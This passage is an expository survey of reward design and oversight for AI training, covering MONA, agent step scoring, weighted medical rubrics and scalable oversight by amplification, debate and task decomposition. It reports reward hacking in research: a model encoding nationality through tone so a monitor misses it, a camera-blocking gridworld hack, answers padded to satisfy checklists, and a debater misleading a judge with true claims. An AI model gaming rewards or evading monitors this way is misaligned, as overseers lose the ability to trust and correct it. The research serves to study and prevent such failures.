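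Short-sighted training on its own would produce a short-sighted agent. The overseer's approval is meant to prevent this by including an estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. For example, an overseer who reads a set of tests can consider whether a program that passed them would do what the customer wants. The agent can then learn to plan ahead, but only as far as its plans make sense to the overseer.

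The estimate must be a forecast, not a report of what happened. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a model that rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on the rewritten text. The experimenters had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the rewrites. MONA prevented this. But when the experimenters based approval on how a separate, fixed model later decided the application, the hints came back because they improved that model's decisions.

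Asking a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden hints and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the rewritten application without understanding why it would score well.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer who agreed with them would have trained the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think it is better to watch for reward hacking and correct it. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that simply contains the expected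 answer to each test.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to measure how much an imperfect overseer hurts performance. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original results, ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with ideal approval led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs. When Heath replaced the ideal approval with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour, there was still no hacking, but the agent did the right thing in only 11.9% of runs. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so too little training may explain much of the shortfall.

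### Step scores and outcomes for agents

An agent's steps are harder to judge than the steps of a proof, because a reasonable action may achieve nothing. *AgentProcessBench* therefore uses three labels: +1 for a step that advances the task, 0 for harmless exploration and −1 for a mistake. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories from four kinds of task. The table shows how many of the steps were correct.

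| Tasks | Correct steps when the agent failed | Correct steps when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 25.5% | 82.3% |
| Research with web tools (GAIA) | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| Use of software functions (BFCL) | 64.3% | 91.8% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 47.3% | 89.3% |

Step scores and outcomes are clearly correlated, but neither determines the other. In the software tasks, nearly two thirds of the steps in failed trajectories were correct, and between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful trajectories were mistakes.

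Part of the difference comes from the labelling rule. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. This prevents an agent from getting credit for careful work based on a mistake, but it makes the sum of the labels depend heavily on when the mistake happens. If the third of ten steps is wrong and every later step depends on it, the labels add up to −6. If the first mistake is at the ninth step instead, they add up to +6, even though both agents may have failed equally badly.

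The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-4B, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make many mistakes. An average of step scores would reward giving up early, much as PURE's minimum step score rewarded "Thank you".

Many developers therefore use both kinds of score. An agent can reach the right answer without evidence for it, and *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) separately scores whether evidence supports the intermediate results. In *AgentProcessBench*, adding step scores to outcome scores made it easier to pick the best of several attempts. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) averages several judgments of each step and adds the outcome reward to that average. It cites experiments with computer-use, text-game and coding agents in which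 training on such a mixture consistently beat training on outcomes alone.

However, more step rewards are not necessarily better. *AttnSR* (2026) uses a model's attention, the weights that indicate how strongly it draws on earlier text, to estimate which steps contributed to the final response. Those steps then get a reward or a penalty depending on whether the trajectory ended better or worse than usual. The benefit came from assigning rewards to the right steps, not merely from adding more of them along the way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports one result in which the best design also depended on model size. Small models benefited from staged rewards, while larger ones learned faster from simpler rewards.

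### Finding the step that went wrong

When an agent fails, its developer usually wants to know which step caused the failure. Scoring every step and picking the worst can give the wrong answer, because the worst-looking step often comes after the real mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page. The failed attempts to recover looked much worse than the click, which had seemed plausible.

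Their method, SOAP, first gives each step i an error score S(i) based on a language model's internal representation of it. It then uses attention to estimate how much each later step relied on step i, and calculates B(i), the average error score of the later steps weighted by that reliance. The final score is

S(i) + γ·B(i),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and here sets how much the later steps count. A harmless-looking click thus gets a high error score if the mess that followed depended on it. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step that human labels called decisive in 23% to 62% of failed trajectories, depending on the test. GPT-4o, an older model, found it in 13% to 44% when it judged the trajectories step by step.

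Whether an error is decisive depends on the whole trajectory. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its AI judge to consider the entire trajectory and look for the error without which the agent could have succeeded. A step can be poor without being decisive, and *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a failed trajectory may contain several poor steps besides the labeled one.

A failure can also have more than one cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace the errors in 95 failed trajectories. The typical error arose 18% of the way through. In 37 of the 88 trajectories with human labels, it arose before the step labeled decisive, often as a false assumption in a plan that the agent acted on later. In 26 of the 95, a second, unrelated mistake by the agents also contributed to the failure, so correcting one step might not have been enough. These figures come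 from Claude's analysis, which no human annotators checked.

A plain text search of 58 trajectories from one widely used test, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also used, showed that a content filter had stopped the agent in charge in 26 of them. In 25 of these 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators nevertheless named a responsible agent and a decisive step for each.

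## Weighted checklists as training rewards

A medical answer has no steps to score like those of a proof, and a program usually can't check whether its advice is right. Developers therefore often do what teachers do with essays, and reward a model according to how much of a checklist its answer meets. With weights w and pass-or-fail verdicts v as before, the reward is

R = (w1·v1 + ... + wn·vn) / (w1 + ... + wn).

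Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the list is.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write weighted checklists for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. One checklist concerns a man with dangerously acidic blood. He needs 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate according to a standard formula, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours. The checklist gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only part of the full amount, and 8 for details of the calculation and the patient.

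An answer that recommended 500 milliequivalents but did everything else on the list would score 17 out of 22, or 0.77. A short answer that recommended 150 and explained why would score 9 out of 22, or 0.41. In this *compensation*, the points for the formula and the details make up for the wrong dose. In training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with a fixed value for each level of importance, but the first answer would still score higher, with 0.81 against 0.49.

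### Why training finds the cheapest criteria

If a model meets criterion i with probability pi, its average reward is

(w1·p1 + ... + wn·pn) / (w1 + ... + wn).

Raising pi from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore adds the same amount whether the model usually meets the other criteria or never does. This would be right if the criteria were additively independent. The amount also doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is to meet. Correctly telling a patient whether to call an ambulance may carry the same weight as reminding them to drink water. A small model can easily learn to put the reminder in every answer, but it may lack the medical knowledge to decide whether an ambulance is needed. Training on this reward will therefore tend to spread the reminders first, much as training on summed step scores taught a model to write introductions instead of solutions.

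Mahmoud and colleagues saw this pattern in medicine and science. Even with a strong training judge, answers improved mainly on criteria that check whether they include particular content, while their factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

### One judge for the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum *explicit aggregation*. They compared it with *implicit aggregation*, in which one judge reads the answer and the full checklist, then gives a single score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation avoids the need to choose a formula, but it hides how the judge weighed the criteria.

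They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with each kind of reward, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle". Implicit aggregation also beat training on scores from a judge without a list, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by 7% on a science test. Those two figures measure the benefit of giving the judge a list, not the advantage of implicit aggregation over a weighted sum.

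The exact weights seem to have mattered little. In a separate test on HealthBench, removing the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines in more detail how the sum fails. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical checklists with about 30 criteria per question. They then scored its answers to HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate physician-written criteria that they kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states that someone needs emergency care.

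Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

After training, the 4B model's answers were about four times as long. It replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which is against wordy or unclear emergency advice. Two AI judges that compared pairs of answers without any criteria also preferred the untrained model in medicine. Among the pairs on which each judge reached a clear verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

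The experimenters then changed one thing at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with triple weight for critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with one extra criterion on relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
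| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Length alone does not explain the fall, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The training data is not an obvious cause either, because a model that learned by imitating sample answers from the same collection, without any reward, reached 66.3. A penalty for drifting away from the untrained model restored appropriateness only when it was so strong that the model learned little.

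Tripling the weight of the critical criteria did not help. In a weighted sum, one criterion can outweigh all the others combined if its weight is large enough, but these weights were too small. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the lists, so if all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have had about a third of the total weight after tripling. A model could still earn most of the reward from the other criteria.

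An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both coverage and appropriateness. On existing HealthBench answers that physicians had labelled, its agreement with them was 0.62, against 0.65 for the average physician, but it did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). No physician graded the newly trained models. The size of the fall also depends on the judge. It was only 8.2 points when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores throughout but ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

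### Editing answers to find the incentive

The experimenters could see the problem in the reward before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

Naming a concrete item from the checklist, without saying anything useful about it, raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a risky and needless test changed it by only 0.3, because the checklist had no criterion against it. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9, a smaller change than the 1.1-point increase from a harmless paraphrase. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the crucial advice and names one more checklist item gains about 6 points.

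When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points. Grouping mainly removed the incentive to add fragments and, at least in these answers, did little to increase the reward for including the key advice.

### Criteria that count only together

If Wk is the total weight of group k, and Sk is 1 when all its criteria hold and 0 otherwise, the grouped reward is

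(W1·S1 + ... + WK·SK) / (W1 + ... + WK).

Suppose the model meets each criterion independently with probability pi. The derivative of the average reward with respect to pi is then

(Wk / total weight) × (product of pj for the other criteria in group k).

Meeting a criterion therefore raises the expected reward only in proportion to the chance that the answer meets the rest of its group. If four equally weighted criteria form a group with 20% of the total weight, the derivative for each criterion is always 0.05 under the sum. Under the grouped rule, it is 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 0.15, if the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, but only 0.2 × 0.3³, or about 0.005, if it meets each of them 30% of the time. The model thus gains much more from completing a nearly complete group than from meeting one more criterion in a group it mostly fails. This may also be why deleting the key advice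 had so little effect, since failing another criterion in a group made no difference where the answer had already failed that group.

The experimenters' full method also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer says. For a patient with neck and stomach pain after a car crash, the method combined 32 criteria into four groups on emergency care, possible causes, tests and clear communication. The emergency group fails if the answer makes the situation sound non-urgent.

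An answer can still make up for failing one group by passing others, because the groups' rewards are added together. The emergency group has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that fails it and passes the other three still gets 75% of the reward. The answers were also still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. These two factors may be why appropriateness recovered only to 36.8, well short of the original 54.1.

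The table also gives more reason to doubt that the all-or-nothing rule was the main cause of the improvement. Giving one mark for the whole list worked just as well, and so did giving each group partial credit (36.3). In all these versions, the judge considered several criteria together.

Part of the loss came from a criterion missing from the checklist. Adding one that requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised appropriateness under the plain sum by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did (8.9). Adding it to the rewritten groups brought appropriateness to 43.1. The new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the comparison is somewhat biased in its favor. Still, the results suggest that the loss came both from combining the criteria by the wrong rule and from information missing from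 the checklist.

### Subjects in which the sum does less harm

The experimenters repeated the comparison in other subjects, this time scoring appropriateness on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out repetition. Training on a sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

Science checklists are harder to satisfy with a passing mention. One criterion, for example, requires deriving a threshold energy. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers. However, correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8 points, which favored overlong answers. Grouping the original science criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. Only the rewritten groups recovered more, at 7.5 points.

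Unrequested material raised the reward even more on writing tasks (by 18.9 points), yet appropriateness improved there, and the experimenters don't know why. In dialogue, most of the fall in appropriateness came from the criterion on repetition, and both AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they weren't shown any criteria. Whether those answers became worse depends on how much repetition matters.

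### Credit that depends on another criterion

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate scores and changes only how a program combines them, so it is a cleaner test of the aggregation rule. Its method, GEAR, reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer fails another criterion that the first depends on. A language model reads each checklist in advance and marks these dependencies.

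Suppose a patient with a potassium level of 3.9 asks about some symptoms. The first criterion is that the answer explains that this level is normal. The second is that it concludes that low potassium is probably not the cause. The conclusion is worth little without the explanation, so the first criterion is a prerequisite for the second. If p1 and p2 are the judge's probabilities that the answer meets each criterion, GEAR replaces p2 with

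q2 = p2 × [p1 + (1 − p1)·λ],

where λ is the share of the credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the second criterion applies at all.

If the answer states the conclusion without the explanation, the scores might be p1 = 0.1 for the explanation and p2 = 0.9 for the conclusion. The explanation is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion, so q2 = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. With equal weights, the plain sum is 0.50 and the GEAR reward is 0.18. If the answer includes the explanation and p1 rises to 0.9, the plain sum is 0.90 and the GEAR reward is 0.86. GEAR makes a large deduction only when the prerequisite is missing.

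Lv and colleagues trained two small models and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tests. They also tried a strict version that removes all credit for a criterion if its prerequisite fails:

| Model | Plain sum | Strict version | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Discounting did not help when the links connected the wrong criteria. With the same number of links placed at random, the first model's medical score was 55.8, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 62.9 for GEAR. Writing each prerequisite into the wording of the dependent criterion and adding up the scores as usual gave about half of GEAR's gain. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties.

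The test scores are also rubric scores, not scores on separate criteria like those for appropriateness. It is therefore rather odd that the models trained on a plain rubric sum ended up with lower rubric scores than those trained with GEAR. This may be because Qwen3-8B supplied the training scores, while the larger Qwen3-32B did the final scoring. If the smaller judge often gave credit for unfounded conclusions, GEAR would have removed some of its mistakes.

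### Why a strict rule helped in one study and not in the other

Mistakes by the judge may also explain why the strict version did worse than a sum, even though grouping had helped in medicine. Suppose an answer meets all eight criteria in a group, and the judge has an independent 90% chance of recognising each one. A program that requires eight passes will give the answer credit only 43% of the time. In the medical experiments, the judge instead read the group as a whole and returned one verdict, so it did not have eight separate chances to fail a good answer.

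The rule requires everything in a group to be met, but the judge giving that single verdict may also have accepted groups that were only mostly met. Partly met criteria accounted for 36% of the mistaken credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

The strict version is also sensitive to small changes in p1. If it removes credit whenever p1 is below 0.5, a rise in p1 from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the second criterion's score from 0 to 0.9. With GEAR and a strong prerequisite, the same increase raises the score only from 0.50 to 0.58.

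The choice of groups matters too. In the medical experiments, a group contained criteria for one part of a consultation. Lv and colleagues instead linked individual criteria, sometimes in chains, so one failure could remove the credit for every criterion that depended on it. Where people had judged that the prerequisite was met, the strict version kept only 23% of the credit the answers deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR. Human checkers also rejected about one in twelve of the links in a sample.

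The two studies also measured different things. Lv and colleagues' scores resemble coverage more than appropriateness. In Doubao-lite's scores, grouping the original medical criteria lowered coverage by 2.1 points, about as much as the strict version lost in the other study. But in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, the same grouping raised coverage by 1.7 points, so the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation. Neither study tested the other's rule with its own judge and criteria. Doing so would show how much each difference matters.

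A developer can limit the damage from a judge's mistakes by being strict about only a few criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise uses a weighted sum. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, groups its criteria into dimensions and gives a dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks a strict rule within it. It then adds the dimension scores, so a high score on one can offset the penalty on another.

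### Ranking answers and training on them

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that the aggregation rule made little difference. They kept the criteria and verdicts the same and measured how often each rule picked the answer people preferred. A plain weighted sum did so 73.2% of the time. Arranging the criteria in a tree gave 72.6%, and another way of setting the weights gave 72.2% without the tree and 72.5% with it. With a second judge, the four results ranged from 71.3% to 73.3%.

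These rules are similar, because averaging the criteria within each branch of a tree and then averaging the branches still produces a weighted sum, with different weights. None of the rules let a failure on one criterion cancel the credit for another, so the comparison provides little evidence about groups or prerequisites. The tree was more useful for judging the criteria than for combining their scores. The judge was better at identifying violated criteria when it could see which broader requirements they belonged to.

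Qian and colleagues also tested the rules only on existing answers. A sum can rank those well and still be a bad training target, because different merits tend to occur together in ordinary answers. Suppose a checklist gives one point for the right medical decision and one for each of ten minor items. A careful answer might get the decision right and include eight items, scoring 9, while a careless one might get it wrong and include three, scoring 3. The sum ranks these two correctly, but training can produce an answer with the wrong decision and all ten items, which scores 10. A test on ordinary answers would hardly ever include an answer like that, which is why editing the answers revealed more.

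The sample answers that raised appropriateness to 66.3 in the medical study fit this account. Each had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so choosing among existing answers by score did no obvious harm. Training directly on the summed score, however, lowered appropriateness to 26.0. The comparison is imperfect because the samples' quality may come mainly from the model that wrote them.

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer further evidence that small differences in ranking can accompany large differences in training. They used judges that return a number for each criterion instead of a pass or fail. If the scores for passes and fails typically differ by 30 on one criterion and by 10 on another, the first has three times the influence even though both have the same weight. Rescaling the scores to remove this imbalance made the rankings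 worse, partly because it magnified random variation in criteria where passes and fails score similarly. Limiting extreme scores worked better.

With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, these limits raised the share of correctly ranked pairs only from 93.4% to 94.0% on one test. But when Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the same judge, its score on a writing test rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the original scores and to 52.2 with the limited ones. In the ranking test, they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer met, so they assumed that the criteria add up.

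A change that makes rankings less precise might even improve training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) still adds up the scores for individual criteria, but it leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a question. If the criteria have equal weights and the selection is always the same size, an answer's average score over many selections equals its score on the full list. The relative weights of the criteria therefore stay the same on average, but a fixed template no longer gets the same reward every time.

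## Task decomposition in scalable oversight

To write a checklist, someone has to know what a good answer contains. Few people know this for a city's entire transport plan or a proof thousands of pages long. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI work that people can't reliably judge unaided. In 2018, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three such methods, all of which replace one hard judgment with several easier ones. They differ in who combines the easier judgments.

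### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how a person, H, could train a question-answering model, X, with the help of copies of X:

1. H reads a question and thinks of a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
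3. H decides how to answer the original question in the light of the sub-answers.
4. X learns to give H's final answer directly, without the sub-questions.
5. The process starts again with the improved X.

At first, X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help from X. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns in turn.

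H recombines the pieces in whatever way H chooses. To compare two designs for a transit system, H might ask which is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Weighing the answers involves value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues hope X will learn these from how H combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, with a hand-written program in the role of H. One puzzle uses a table that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number. To find where 5 ends up after four moves, the program asks where it ends up after two. If the answer is 12, the program then asks where 12 ends up after two more. To find the total of many values in another puzzle, the program splits them into two groups and adds the two totals. Addition is therefore only one of many ways to combine answers. X learned all five puzzles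 almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show whether people can break down real tasks in this way.

### Recursive reward modeling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues apply a similar idea to rewards. A person trains a first agent on a task that is easy to judge. That agent helps the person judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second agent helps with a third, and so on. If the harder task is to write a fantasy novel, the first agent might summarise the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The person combines these reports into an overall evaluation and uses it to train the second agent.

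Leike and colleagues warn that the reports must cover everything that matters, because training could make any neglected aspect of the novel worse. They suggest having one agent propose a list of aspects and another look for omissions. But even a complete list may not be enough if the aspects interact. The plot and the characters may each look fine in separate reports, although the events of chapter four give the heroine no reason to change as she does in chapter five. A fixed weighted sum of the reports' scores can't account for this mismatch, but a person who reads both reports can notice it, provided they contain the relevant details, and mark the novel down. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent.

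### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest between two AI systems. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where someone should go on holiday, one system, Alice, might suggest Alaska and the other, Bob, might suggest Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The best destination depends on every argument they could have had, but the judge hears only one line of argument. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a good opponent will attack any answer that has a serious weakness.

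In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose the pixels. A judge can therefore do well while seeing very little of the whole, if the right adversaries choose what it sees.

In a debate, a debater states how the pieces combine and the opponent may attack that statement or one of the pieces, but nobody puts all the pieces together. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, Bob challenges the 11, because the correct figure is 10. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge's only other task is to add. Irving and colleagues say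 that this kind of procedure "works perfectly" when a simple operation such as addition combines the considerations, but they are unsure about other cases.

Judging each step separately can fail when the steps involve chance. Suppose Alice reports that 100 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads. Each toss is plausible, so Bob can't fault any of them, but the probability of the whole sequence is about 1 in 10^30. Irving and colleagues discuss this problem for simulations with random steps and leave it open.

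Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could mislead the judge with true claims. The three true sentences of the misleading hospital report would work this way, because the opponent has to dispute one of them and none is false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have claimed. The opponent can dispute the answer to that question instead of a single claim, and explain why the claims are misleading together.

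### Sub-questions and sums

People sometimes treat these methods as though they assumed that value is additive. But it is one thing to claim that a person can answer a question Q with the help of sub-questions Q1, ..., Qk and their answers A1, ..., Ak,

A = h(Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak),

and another to claim that an output's score is a sum of scores for its parts,

S = s1 + ... + sn.

Amplification needs the formula for A but not the one for S. The function h can be any reasoning a person can carry out and check. The sub-answers can be facts or explanations instead of scores, and H chooses each sub-question after reading the earlier answers. To judge the chapter in which the butler enters the library, H could ask where the butler was that night according to earlier chapters, learn that he was in Vienna, and reject the chapter.

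When two outputs have the same local scores but deserve different verdicts, no rule for aggregating those scores can tell them apart, but H can ask another question. Such examples therefore show that adding up local scores doesn't work in general, but they don't refute amplification. Amplification fails when H doesn't think of the right question or can't take in enough of the answers. Its success on a task would not justify adding up scores for the parts of the result.

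### A proposal that adds rewards for the parts

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, do propose to add. They want human judgment to keep its influence on AI systems that outperform people, even as human values change. In their design, a planner splits a difficult task into subtasks. A model of roughly human ability, which people regularly retrain, solves each subtask and judges the solution. The planner then assembles the solutions, and a program checks the result for correctness. If R is the reward for passing that check and r1, ..., rn are the rewards for the subtasks, the planner's reward is

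R + r1 + ... + rn.

No judge evaluates whether people would want the assembled solution. Mai and colleagues instead rely on what they call the *part-to-complete generalization* hypothesis, which holds that if training favours subtask solutions aligned with human values, the complete solutions will be aligned too. They expect this to hold to some extent, because the planner may learn the intention behind the judgments.

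An example of the risk is an assistant that has to book a restaurant for a group. It can do all three subtasks well: ask a guest for their preferred restaurants, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. A good plan is to ask all the guests, find a restaurant on every list, and book it. A bad plan is to book a table at each restaurant as soon as a guest names it, and only afterwards look for one that suits everyone.

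Suppose three guests each name two restaurants, and only one restaurant is on all three lists. The good plan makes one booking and the bad plan makes six. If each subtask earns a reward of 1, both plans get 3 for the subtasks. If the program checks only that the group has a table at a restaurant everyone likes, both also get R = 1, for a total of 4. Information is lost because the scores don't record the bad plan's five unnecessary bookings.

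As with step scores, the sum also rewards padding, because the planner decides how many subtasks there are. Ten well-executed subtasks with a wrong result would earn 10, compared with 4 for three with a correct result. Averaging the subtask rewards would remove this incentive, but it still wouldn't distinguish the two restaurant plans.

Mai and colleagues suggest three safeguards, one of which is to restrict how the planner may assemble solutions. They point out that a ban on nested loops could have prevented the bad plan, which loops over the guests and, for each guest, over the restaurants that guest names. But a plan with a single loop could still book each guest's favourite restaurant, making three bookings where one was needed. The ban would also rule out harmless plans, such as asking each of several restaurants about each of several dates.

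They also recommend subtasks that are about as hard as a human-level judge can manage, because very small subtasks leave more of the logic to the assembly. This seems sensible, since a judge who assessed finding and booking the restaurant as a single subtask could see the extra bookings. However, the method is for tasks that are too complex for this judge to assess as a whole, so some interactions will always cross subtask boundaries. The reward for extra subtasks also pushes the planner towards smaller ones.

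The remaining suggestion is to give the judge a summary of the complete solution. Of the three, only this one has the judge assess the whole, and it would expose the bad plan if the summary mentioned six bookings. But a summary can leave out the detail that matters, as happened when OpenAI's models summarised novels. If the planner writes the summary, training may reward it for leaving such details out.

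According to Mai and colleagues, an unintended solution would be hard to get past oversight because it would have to satisfy many separate checks. Yet the plan with six bookings satisfies every check on its subtasks. Mai and colleagues report no experiment, but they suggest one in which non-experts judge only the parts of risky tasks that normally require an expert. Experts could then assess the complete results.

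### What small contributions can achieve

The non-profit organisation Ought studied task decomposition under the name *factored cognition*. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a course on AI safety, describes the central question of factored cognition as whether people who don't know the big picture can solve hard problems through small contributions that need little context. For example, somebody who knows no physics might have 15 minutes to answer a question about supersymmetry, with help from 100 assistants. Each assistant also has 15 minutes and can call on 100 more assistants. The answer can draw on about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

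Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification requires less than this picture suggests. Several copies of X under a person's direction need to do only slightly better than one copy alone, because X learns from the better answers and the next round starts from the improved X. The copies can work one after another, so the method also suits sequential tasks. They also have no careers to protect or rivals to outdo. Human organisations have all these problems and still achieve things that no individual could.

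Critics object that some faults and insights are visible only to someone who sees the whole. Someone could confirm that every logic gate in a computer works correctly and still not know whether the program it is running steals passwords. Cutting a task into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to check but leaves more work for whoever recombines them. Similarly, nobody will notice that results from two distant fields are the same unless one person sees both. Some work does divide well, as assembly lines show, but a general method of oversight has to divide the sub-problems too, and a single sub-problem that can't be divided may be enough to make the answer wrong.

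The critics also doubt that selfishness explains most of the trouble in organisations, since small teams with a common goal still struggle to share what they know. Workers in a large tree may pass a persuasive mistake further up than a true but dull claim, even if they are all honest.

A good sub-question can bring scattered facts together to some extent. In the story about Anna and the ferry, asking for every statement about how people reach the island would show one reader all three conflicting sentences, but someone has to suspect that travel to the island matters before they would ask.

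In another reply, Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole, but note that X only has to learn the answers and may find a way to reach them by considering the whole problem. This addresses the worry about efficiency better than the worry about insight, because training pushes X towards the answers that H reached with the copies' help. If X reaches a different answer through an insight that H and the copies can't reconstruct, training penalizes that answer as a mistake, much as an overseer in MONA would discourage a brilliant move that looked like a blunder.

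*AGISF Week 4* cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs with expert advisers, and takes the result as a sign that better judgment matters more than the number of people. But the team voted on moves, and every voter could see the whole board, so the match tested pooling opinions more than dividing a problem.

The research group EleutherAI tested division more directly, using the early language model GPT-3. The task was to evaluate functions, each defined by two calls to the previous one. One prompt had the model list the values it needed, and another had it combine them:

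| Levels of functions | Correct when answered directly | Correct when split up |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| Two | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Three | 0.0% | 0.9% |

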